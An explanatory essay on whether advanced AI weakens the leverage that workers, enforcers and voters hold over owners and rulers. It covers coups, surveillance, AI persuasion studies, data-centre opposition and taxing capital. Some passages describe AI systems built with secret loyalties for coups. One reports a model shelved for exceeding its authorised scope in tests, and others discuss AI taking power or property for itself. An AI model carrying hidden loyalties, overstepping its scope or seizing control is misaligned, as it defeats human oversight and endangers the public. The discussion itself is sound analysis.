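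The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of those with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit had not risen from 37 per cent.

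The clearest sign of harm to workers is among the young. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They did not find the same pattern across the workforce.

None of these figures measures leverage, meaning the harm people can do by refusing to cooperate. Labour's share records what workers are paid, but a small group that costs little to employ can still stop a company, as the engine builders at Chevrolet could in 1937. A firm that uses AI to draft letters or check code counts as an adopter, but it may still close within a day if its staff walk out. Recent graduates had little leverage to begin with, because employers could easily replace them. If employers hire fewer graduates, experienced staff may even gain leverage,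 because fewer people will be trained to replace them.

The figures also don't prove that workers' leverage is safe. In the simulation Kulveit and colleagues use, wages are still rising shortly before they collapse, so good pay and high employment could continue until quite late. Strikes would be a better test. If a company that had automated much of its work could keep running through a long walkout without hiring replacements, its workers would have lost leverage, even if wage and employment figures had not shown it. The test would have to cover the repair crews and electricians that data centres need, as well as office staff.

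## Whether advanced AI could replace willing enforcers and persuade the public

An owner whose factories ran without workers would still need someone to keep intruders out and would need voters not to tax away the factories' output. Police, judges and officials now protect property, and each of them can refuse. So even if strikes no longer gave workers leverage, owners would still depend on other people, unless AI could enforce orders that people won't carry out or persuade the public to accept fortunes it would otherwise vote to shrink.

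### Why even a dictator needs supporters

In August 1991, the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and other senior officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They put tanks on the streets of Moscow and planned an assault on the Russian parliament, but officers of the KGB unit that was to lead it refused to go ahead. The coup collapsed after three days. Despite their high office, its leaders had needed other people to carry out the assault.

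The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues developed selectorate theory to explain whose refusal matters to a ruler. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) defines the "selectorate" as everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the "winning coalition" as the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The winning coalition may be nearly half the voters in a democracy, but only a few generals, police chiefs and party officials in a dictatorship.

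The size of the coalition a ruler needs affects what he spends money on. Suppose clinics cost 100 to build and are worth 1 to each citizen. If he needs 500 supporters, pleasing them as much with cash would cost 500, so he builds the clinics. If he needs only ten, he can give them 1 each, for a total of 10, and spend nothing on everyone else.

A simplified version of the theory also shows how much a ruler can keep. He collects R a year and pays each of his W supporters z. A challenger promises to spend everything on his own supporters in his first year, or R/W each. But after that he will choose his supporters afresh from the S members of the selectorate, so anyone who defects to him has only a W/S chance of keeping a place. If people value each year's income at a fraction d of the previous year's, the ruler's supporters stay loyal when:

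z/(1 − d) ≥ R/W + d(W/S)z/(1 − d)

The ruler must therefore spend at least this share of his revenue on them:

(1 − d)/(1 − dW/S)

The table uses revenue of 1,000 and d = 0.9.

| Supporters needed | People eligible | Ruler spends | Each supporter gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 182 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 110 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 101 | 10.10 |
| 10 | 20 | 182 | 18.20 |

If machines replaced most soldiers and police, the ruler would need fewer supporters. He would keep a little more money for himself, his remaining supporters would become much richer, and he would lose his reason to build clinics. But automation could also reduce the number of people able to do the remaining jobs, such as maintaining the ruler's AI. If he needed ten supporters and only 20 people were qualified, he would have to spend as much on those ten as he once spent on 500.

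The formula treats loyalty as something a ruler buys. It leaves out conscience and fear of being on the losing side, which probably influenced the Soviet officers more than money did.

### Seizing power with few accomplices

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that coups have always needed many people's cooperation, which helps to protect even established democracies, and that advanced AI could end this need in three ways. A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalty to themselves into systems that a government later adopted. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use the resulting advantage in strategy, weapons design and hacking to gain power until nobody could stop it.

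Private owners could do only some of this. A factory owner can replace his managers and guards with AI, but private guards can lose to a determined crowd, as the Carnegie company's did at Homestead. Only someone who controls a state can lawfully replace soldiers, police or judges. The few people who direct the training of widely used AI systems could give those systems hidden loyalties, and they and the officials who work with them could gain exclusive access to advanced AI. Other wealthy people, such as Walmart's heirs or a landlord with 10,000 flats, are not in a position to do either.

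Such a coup would threaten most of the economic elite, because a ruler with an army of machines would have little reason to respect anyone's shares and the courts could not force him to. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse treat takeover by the people who control superintelligent AI as a separate danger from AI escaping control. They recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and giving many parties access to the best systems.

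Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind. The argument assumes that AI could do the work of an army and that rival officials and companies would not notice or react in time. The argument's historical part is better supported, because soldiers' refusal to cooperate has stopped real coups. But many coups have succeeded with a few regiments while everyone else stayed at home, so the need for cooperation has never fully protected against them.

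### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Governments already use AI to help control crowds. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether it works. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government purchasing contracts for deals with makers of facial-recognition software. In one of these deals, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

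Police bought more of this software after local unrest, mostly in the following quarter, along with more high-resolution cameras. Forces that bought more of the software later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

Police buy facial-recognition AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing unrest in places with and without it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. They found that weather that usually encourages protest had less effect in prefectures, the level of government below the province, where the police had already acquired more of the software. Software bought by hospitals, schools and public banks made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect how rich or modern a place was.

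This fits the model of coordinated refusal, in which a higher expected penalty deters most people from protesting, so there are few to punish. But news reports record unrest rather than discontent, which may have grown while few people protested. Beraja and colleagues also say that China's political stability does not yet depend mainly on AI. The software reduced the number of willing enforcers the state needed, but officers still had to arrest the people it identified.

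The arrangement was profitable for the owners of AI companies. Two years after winning its first police contract in an area with unrest, a company had produced about 49 per cent more software than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary customers. It was also three times as likely to have begun exporting. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government has a reason to respect the property of companies that make software it wants. Other Chinese owners have no such protection. The researchers say the authorities detained Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, for months after he angered the Communist Party.

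Democratic governments use similar systems. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six, including number-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a police platform in China. They found many of the same features that enable repression in both democracies and autocracies, such as weak rules against misuse and staff who did not follow the procedures for human oversight. They had expected these features to differ greatly. The six systems were chosen partly because the public record on them was good, so they can't show how common these faults are. But the findings suggest that people may stop acting as a check on force before machines replace them, because officers who approve whatever the software recommends are no longer making the decisions.

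### AI against champion debaters

If AI could change what people believe, owners would need less force. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI persuades people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

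The human persuaders had strong incentives. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, helped choose the topics, were paid to research them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

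| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in an online tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been speed. They wrote replies of about 294 words in less than a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Persuasion depended more on the number of claims than on their truth, and participants mostly couldn't tell which ones were false.

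In the fourth experiment, participants received £1 and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Most voters will also not spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger about tax, as these participants did after volunteering for paid studies.

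### From one proposal to a whole economic order

Belief in an economic order is harder to maintain than support for a single proposal. It includes views about who deserves what, whether poor children can get ahead and whether any alternative would work, and people test these views against daily life. A woman whom AI has talked out of supporting a wealth tax still has to pay her rent. A single conversation that loses most of its effect within a year could not sustain her belief in the whole economic order against that kind of experience.

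Repeated conversations with chatbots might persuade the public. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, but Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether the effects accumulate. They also point out that the companies that build chatbots could influence public debate by choosing which positions their models argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. A chatbot that mildly favoured existing property rules for years might influence opinion more than one brilliant argument, but no experiment has tested this.

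Owners may not need anything so ambitious, because they can often protect their wealth by winning particular votes. California's billionaire tax would have passed if just over 2.8 per cent of voters had switched from no to yes. In the experiments, 48 per cent of people who first opposed a proposal supported it after talking to AI. At that rate, the tax's supporters could have won by having AI talk to about one in nine of its opponents just before the vote. The real figure would be higher, since some participants would have changed their answers anyway and the billionaires could have used AI too. But the effect only needs to last until people vote. A measure like Proposition 42, which only another popular vote can undo, would remain law long after the effect had faded.

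### Why an elite might want a divided public

Cheap persuasion might also change what an elite wants the public to think. In *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025), an elite needs majority support for whatever policy it prefers, but its preference may change from year to year. If 80 per cent of people support its present policy and it later wants the opposite, it must change the minds of 30 per cent of the population. If 55 per cent support the policy, it must change the minds of only 5 per cent. When the cost of persuasion rises with the square of that share, as in some of Kunievsky's examples, the larger change costs 36 times as much.

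A single elite therefore has a reason to move opinion towards an even split, and never away from one. The cheaper persuasion becomes, the faster the elite moves opinion. Kunievsky calls this polarisation, meaning only that people are evenly divided, whether or not they hate each other.

Two rival elites that alternate in power may behave differently, because an evenly divided public is also easy for the other side to win over. Suppose a policy is worth 100 to each of them, moving opinion by 10 points costs 25 and moving it by 20 points costs 100. An elite with 70 per cent support for its policy is then safe for the moment, because its rival would have to spend as much as it could gain. If persuasion becomes four times cheaper, the elite needs 90 per cent support to be safe. If it becomes more than about six times cheaper, the rival can profitably overturn even unanimous support, so neither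 side gains from trying to build a secure majority. Similarly, in Kunievsky's long-run simulations, competition can encourage broad agreement when persuasion is expensive, but opinion returns to an even split when it is very cheap.

Kunievsky's model suits political parties better than owners of wealth. Owners want secure property and low taxes on it, and this changes little from year to year. In the model, an elite whose aims are unlikely to change has little reason to break up a majority that already supports it. The model also assumes that persuasion always works at a known price and that people do not become more suspicious as they see more of it.

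### Who else could use the tools

AI would help the public too. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could let small charities and local campaigners compete with much richer opponents. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes tools that help people find common ground. In one study, an AI system suggested politer wording to Americans arguing about gun control. They accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions and came to respect their opponents' right to disagree more. In another, AI drafted statements from a group's written opinions, and the group's members preferred these to statements written by people. Tenants who don't know whether their neighbours would join a rent strike could use such a tool to find out what they all want. If they could all see the answer, they would also have some of the common knowledge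 they need to act together.

But wealthy campaigns would still find it easier to reach people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. A tenants' group using AI would still have far less to spend on advertising than a billionaire. Surveillance favours the powerful even more. A protester may be able to use facial-recognition software, but the government holds the identity photographs and can arrest the people it identifies.

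People might also stop believing arguments they suspect come from a machine. There is little sign of this so far, and studies have not found that telling people AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive. Distrust would not necessarily hurt owners either. If manipulation left voters trusting nobody, they might not trust a government to tax the rich.

### Machines that refuse and machines that overstep

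An owner who replaced people with AI would depend on the AI and on the people who train it. Egypt's medieval sultans had a similar problem. They bought enslaved foreign soldiers, called mamluks, partly because outsiders seemed less likely to side with local rivals. In 1250 the mamluks killed the sultan and took power. Even if an owner's AI had no ambitions of its own, a few engineers at another company who controlled its updates could demand a great deal from him, as the ten irreplaceable supporters could from their ruler.

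Some developers have published rules that tell their AI to refuse certain orders. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic forbids its Claude models to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its military or its economy, even at Anthropic's own request. The company says such seizures have historically needed the help of many people, including soldiers, officials and employees, whose ability to refuse was a check, and it wants Claude's refusal to replace that check. It tells Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power openly and by a fair process, and whether courts, elections or the press can still hold that person to account. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using its models for mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation.

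Anthropic's rules would do little to stop ordinary efforts to protect a fortune. The constitution accepts that people seek power and advantage by legitimate means all the time, so Claude could presumably help a billionaire write advertisements against a wealth tax. The rules are also weaker than a soldier's conscience in one respect, because a company can change them for every copy of a model at once. Anthropic says that some of its specialised models fall outside the constitution, and neither company's rules bind anyone who trains their own model. A model may also break its written rules under pressure.

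In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). An owner would need a mechanical police force to do only what it was told, and a leading developer could not yet count on that from its newest model. This is very different from an officer refusing to attack a parliament, because a system that does more than its owner allowed may endanger the crowd as easily as the owner.

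An AI's unreliability matters most to someone who has already dismissed the people who could step in. A warehouse owner who still has staff can switch off a faulty robot and call them. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that anyone who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it, because he could not easily use people to control it. An attempted human takeover could therefore give an AI with its own aims a chance to take power instead.

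This danger should deter a cautious owner, but it may not last. If engineers learn to make AI do exactly what its owner orders, AI will refuse orders only if someone has deliberately trained it to. Even now, the danger may not deter a desperate ruler. OpenAI could tolerate delaying a product, but a dictator whose soldiers are deserting may prefer an unreliable army to none.

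## Why fortunes made from AI may need more public acceptance

Advanced AI might one day let owners manage without workers or guards, but AI companies need a lot from the public while they build it. They run their models in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and each one needs land, a power supply and permits from officials whom voters can replace. The owners' wealth is mostly in shares, which investors value on the expectation that the companies will finish these data centres and find customers for them. Governments are among those customers, and they also protect the companies' premises and trade secrets.

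AI models learned from text, pictures and computer code that millions of people made, and the companies rarely asked their permission. This gives the public a good argument for a share of the profits but little leverage, because the companies already have the material. In 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought. The company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, but only for downloading pirated copies. People have much more leverage over data centres that companies have not yet built.

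### Neighbours who refused

Several research groups count the American data centres that local opposition has stopped or delayed. Data Center Watch's figures appear in Fortune (2026), its own *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap Pro's figures appear in Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), and Relae's appear in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

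| Tracker | Period | What it counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | – | $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

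Heatmap Pro's total is twice Relae's for the same three months, and Heatmap thinks its own total is too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned cost. Data Center Watch counts delayed projects, so some of the projects in its total may still open. Opposition stopped far more projects in 2026 than in 2025, but the figures don't show a steady rise, since Data Center Watch's total fell by almost half from the first quarter to the second.

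Most objections to data centres concern the buildings more than their owners. Residents who fought a 500-acre project in Virginia feared noise and light pollution and complained of secrecy, according to The Real Deal (2025). In Memphis, Black-led groups challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI data centre. An organiser in northern Florida, quoted in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), said the people he and his colleagues canvassed almost always brought up data centres and utility bills. Critics also say data centres create too few permanent jobs to justify their tax breaks. The number of active opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026).

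On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and backed new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In the other, voters in Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, rejected extra public hearings for large industrial projects. Other trackers counted up to 47 measures. Many of the limits are narrow. Some apply only to data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others last only 180 days. The electorate was also small. Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted 265,967 votes in total, 77 per cent of them for restrictions, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article for a campaigning news outlet.

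An opposition group cited by Mother Jones estimates that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to one. On the same day, Californians rejected Proposition 40, whose opponents had outspent its supporters by about ten to one. So money can't be the whole explanation for either result. Voters who support a wealth tax have to trust politicians with the revenue, whereas a ban on data centres raises none. Californians also worried that billionaires would leave and take their tax payments with them, but a developer's threat to leave is welcome to people who fear noise and higher bills.

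### What Texas paused

The most striking refusal came from Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who had encouraged data centres to come. On 3 August 2026, he ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the state's main electricity grid. ERCOT, which runs that grid, responded the same day. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT halted "Batch Zero", its first joint study of large new power users, and stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on.

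Abbott's order did not ban construction. It probably left out projects in about 50 counties that ERCOT doesn't serve and projects that generate all their own power on site, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). On 21 September, Abbott separately told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres, a pause that ended in mid-November. ERCOT had not publicly lifted the grid pause by 28 November and was due to report on the audit by 10 December.

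The queue held more than 1,800 requests for a total of 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of them from data centres. Texas has never used much more than 90 gigawatts at once. Many of these projects were speculative. In June, the chair of the state's utility commission predicted that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". In September, ERCOT conditionally put 204 projects, with a demand of 66 gigawatts, in its top tier and excluded 373 others that had asked for 302 gigawatts. Totals for cancelled investment also overstate the loss, since some of the cancelled projects would never have opened anyway.

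Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised an immediate statewide moratorium. Musk spent $224 million on elections in Texas, and both candidates he preferred lost, according to Slade and colleagues. An NBC exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters nationally called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress. But The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy in a pre-election poll of Wisconsin voters. Anger about data centres probably helped Hinojosa, but nobody can say whether she would have lost without it.

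### How many projects simply moved

The trackers count cancelled projects by site, so their totals don't show how often a developer built the same project elsewhere. Individual cases suggest moving is common. After Microsoft withdrew from a site in Wisconsin in October 2025, it said it would look for another in the same part of the state, according to Blackridge Research's *How Data Center Moratoriums Are Reshaping Global Site Selection*. Diode, the developer in Virginia, said it would "shift our focus elsewhere". Some developers don't need to move. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began within weeks. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026) reports that other developers have challenged refusals in court, with some success.

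Opposition changed where companies could build and made building slower and more expensive, but it did not stop the industry from growing. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite images to measure construction, which should have slowed if most cancelled projects had been abandoned. Developers started 8.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity between July and September, down from a record 11.7 gigawatts in the spring but still 55 per cent more than a year earlier. October was the second-busiest month on record. In total, 58 gigawatts were under construction, compared with 65 gigawatts already operating.

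Moving data centres elsewhere may become harder. Nine states, with 41 per cent of the country's planned data-centre capacity, now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. Some other countries are also less welcoming. Officials in Seoul announced that a new data centre would need the consent of most residents within 200 metres, and opposition has disrupted about $42 billion of investment in Europe, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*. SpaceX hopes to put data centres in orbit, where they would have no neighbours, but officials would still have to license the launches.

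Investors have noticed the opposition. CNA's *Investors cooled on data center stocks in third quarter, filings show* (2026), a Reuters report, found that 138 funds sold all their data-centre shares between July and September, while 119 bought in for the first time. The number of institutional holders fell by less than 1 per cent. Technology shares fell after the election, and SpaceX lost 4 per cent the next morning. But new limits can enrich the owners of data centres that are already running. As National Law Review observed, these owners face less competition when it becomes harder to build other data centres, so they may be able to charge higher rents.

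### What the polls asked

Three-quarters of Americans told Heatmap Pro and Embold Research in August 2026 that they would oppose a data centre "near where they live". A year earlier, opinion had been roughly evenly split. Six in ten people told the Pew Research Center that they would not be comfortable with a new data centre in their area, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). In Ohio, 55 per cent of adults opposed construction in their own communities and 57 per cent supported legal restrictions, including caps on power use.

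These questions are about data centres near people's homes, so the answers are a poor guide to what people think of AI fortunes. Someone can oppose a data centre across the road and still own shares in the company that wants to build it. Others may think AI founders have far too much money but be happy to live near a data centre if it pays for the local school. The exit poll covered AI as well as data centres, but voters who call an issue a major factor may be for or against it. To learn whether people accept AI fortunes, pollsters would have to ask who should own the companies and how to divide their profits.

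### How automation could make inequality permanent

Opposition to data centres gives people leverage over owners who still want to build them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines could do everything, inequality would grow without limit unless governments redistributed wealth.

Their argument depends on whether capital, meaning machines, buildings and other productive assets, can replace labour. Until now, the two have mostly been complements. A third hammer barely helps a worker with two hands, so as owners add equipment, each piece earns less and workers become more valuable. If robots can work without people, capital becomes a substitute for labour, and new robots stay useful however many there are.

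The table shows the difference in a made-up economy with 100 workers. Output is 2KL/(K + L) when capital K and labour L are complements and (K + L)/2 when they are perfect substitutes. Each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and owners earn, on each unit of capital, what one more unit would add.

| Units of capital | Wages if complements | Owners' income if complements | Wages if substitutes | Owners' income if substitutes |
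|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 900 | 162 | 18 | 50 | 450 |
| 9,900 | 196 | 2 | 50 | 4,950 |

When capital and labour are complements, owners who all accumulate more capital end up with less, because nearly all the benefit goes to workers. In practice, new inventions have kept creating uses for more equipment, and owners in rich countries have received between 20 and 40 per cent of national income. If capital instead substitutes for labour, owners get all the benefit of accumulating more, so inequality can rise very sharply even if wages don't fall.

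Income from capital is much more unequal than income from work. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of those shares, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95 after full automation. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

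Wealth inequality could then keep rising, because rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns. They can invest in private companies closed to small savers, whose share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. If a rich family earned 10 per cent a year, everyone else earned 8 per cent, and they all reinvested everything, the family's wealth relative to everyone else's would grow about sixfold every century. Today, the family's heirs might squander the money or lose out to talented newcomers. Trammell and Patel expect trusts to restrain the heirs, and AI to do the work of talented newcomers for whoever owns it.

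### Taxing capital that can move

Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. In the example, a yearly tax of just under 2 per cent of the rich family's wealth would stop its lead from growing. A one-time tax of 5 per cent, like the one in Proposition 40, would set the family back by less than three years. They would also tax large inheritances heavily, because people care less about their heirs' money than their own, so the tax would not reduce saving much.

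Taxing capital would be fairer than it is now in one respect, because nobody would need a reward for hard work. But it would slow growth more, because growth would come from reinvested profits. The economist Tom Holden objected that governments should tax consumption instead, since differences in consumption make some lives more comfortable than others. Trammell and Patel replied that taxing consumption could equalise living standards but would leave the same few people with ownership and the power that comes with it.

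The harder problem is that owners could move their capital abroad. At present a factory needs skilled workers nearby, but robot factories could go almost anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, she will have twice as much in the other country as in the first after about a decade. If it earns 100 per cent, this takes less than a year. Land can't move, but Trammell and Patel estimate that land and other natural resources bring in only about 5 per cent of world income, so taxing them could not reduce inequality much.

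### Who would honour the title to a galaxy

Trammell and Patel assume that courts and governments will keep respecting private property however large fortunes become, even if they include whole galaxies. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi accepts that their conclusion follows from this assumption but finds the assumption hard to believe. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human property law in a world of superintelligent machines to waving a written claim of ownership at the sea. If ownership lasts only while others recognise it, as Hume and Searle thought, someone would have to keep recognising the owners' claims, and it is not clear who would have a reason to.

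If voters still control the government, thezvi expects them to tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. If they don't, whoever controls it, perhaps a small group of people or the AI systems themselves, will decide who keeps what. He doesn't expect today's shareholders to keep their property undisturbed for centuries in either case. Trammell and Patel's argument seems to depend on a state strong enough to protect enormous fortunes but unable to tax them. They have a partial answer, because states that compete for mobile capital might protect it well and tax it lightly, as small tax havens do now.

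AI systems might also come to own property, which would help them trade and sign contracts. If they did, thezvi thinks they would soon hold nearly all the capital, because they would invest it better than people could. They might then respect one another's property and take everyone else's. Many governments have protected one group's property while seizing another's, so people who own nothing would not necessarily benefit if respect for human owners broke down.

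Trammell and Patel hope that ordinary people could keep some power after their work had lost its value. They point out that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and they imagine a system that gives people enough destructive power to demand a say in the laws. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that people's share of useful military force would also fall to nothing. Even if he is wrong, giving many people the ability to cause destruction is dangerous, and they could hardly use it in an ordinary dispute about taxes.

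Critics also disagree about whether inequality would matter. If nobody aged and everyone lived in great comfort, which a very small tax could pay for, thezvi would not mind other people owning galaxies. But he accepts that people are often right to fear inequality because wealth turns into power.

### Who would control the concessions

Economists, politicians and AI companies have suggested several ways to share the gains from AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys many of them, including universal basic income and "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a stake in productive assets.

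| Concession | Who controls it | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income paid from taxes | The legislature | An ordinary vote |
| Public wealth fund | Managers whom the government appoints | The legislature cuts the payments or spends the fund |
| Shares that individuals own | Each shareholder | The holder sells them, or the state takes them |
| Founder's promise to give | The founder | He changes his mind before he pays |

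Growiec and colleagues conclude that a basic income would reduce inequality for long only if it was funded by a tax on capital and rose with owners' income. In the made-up economy with robots, a payment set at a tenth of owners' income would rise from 45 to 495 as capital grew from 900 units to 9,900. A payment fixed at 45 would shrink from 9 per cent of national income to less than 1 per cent. They also point out that a government can't easily share profits that go to foreign owners. If a country has no AI companies of its own, it makes little difference to its people whether those profits go to foreigners or to AI systems that own themselves.

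Alaska shows how much the legal details of a public fund matter. Since 1976, its constitution has required the state to save part of its oil revenue in a fund, and since 1982 residents have received a yearly payment from the earnings. Politicians can't spend the fund's capital unless voters amend the constitution, but the constitution doesn't guarantee the payment. In 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor cut the payment by half to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had acted lawfully.

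Founders' promises are the easiest to break. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Such pledges are usually moral commitments that no court would enforce, and founders still choose the recipients and the timing. They can't take back shares they have given to a foundation, but they may continue to choose its directors.

Shares that individuals own are harder to revoke, because they rest on the same rules as the founder's shares. A billionaire who asked a court to cancel ten million small shareholdings would weaken the principle that protects his large one. But people in need may sell their shares to the rich, as many Russians did with the privatisation vouchers that the government gave every citizen in 1992. The protection would be stronger if the shares carried votes and people could not sell them.

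### Repairing legitimacy or buying time

Supporters of these proposals can argue that AI fortunes have a legitimacy deficit, in Beetham's sense. They can say that the models were built partly from the public's work, and that the public also pays for new power lines and loses jobs, so a share of the profits would pay people for what they contributed. Some of the concessions to towns also address residents' complaints. Microsoft has promised to pay its new data centres' full share of power and infrastructure costs. Staff at Texas's utility commission have proposed a standard contract that would make large users pay the full cost of their grid connections. If residents mainly object to higher bills, such terms give them what they want.

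Sceptics reply that owners are generous while they need permission and may stop once they don't. Developers spend heavily before they have a permit, which is why neighbours can stop a $10 billion project. Once the town has approved it, state law often protects the owner's right to finish and run it, even if later voters object. The public therefore loses leverage with each data centre approved, and companies have already started building those that will supply much of the next few years' computing power.

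The sceptics are probably right about pledges and payments that a legislature could cut, because nothing would keep these going if people lost their leverage. They are less persuasive about voting shares, or a fund whose capital and payments are both protected by the constitution, since these would give people some control that did not depend on the owners' goodwill. Few AI companies have offered anything of this kind. A town could ask for part-ownership of a data centre before issuing the permit, but it might lose the project to a neighbouring town that asked for less.
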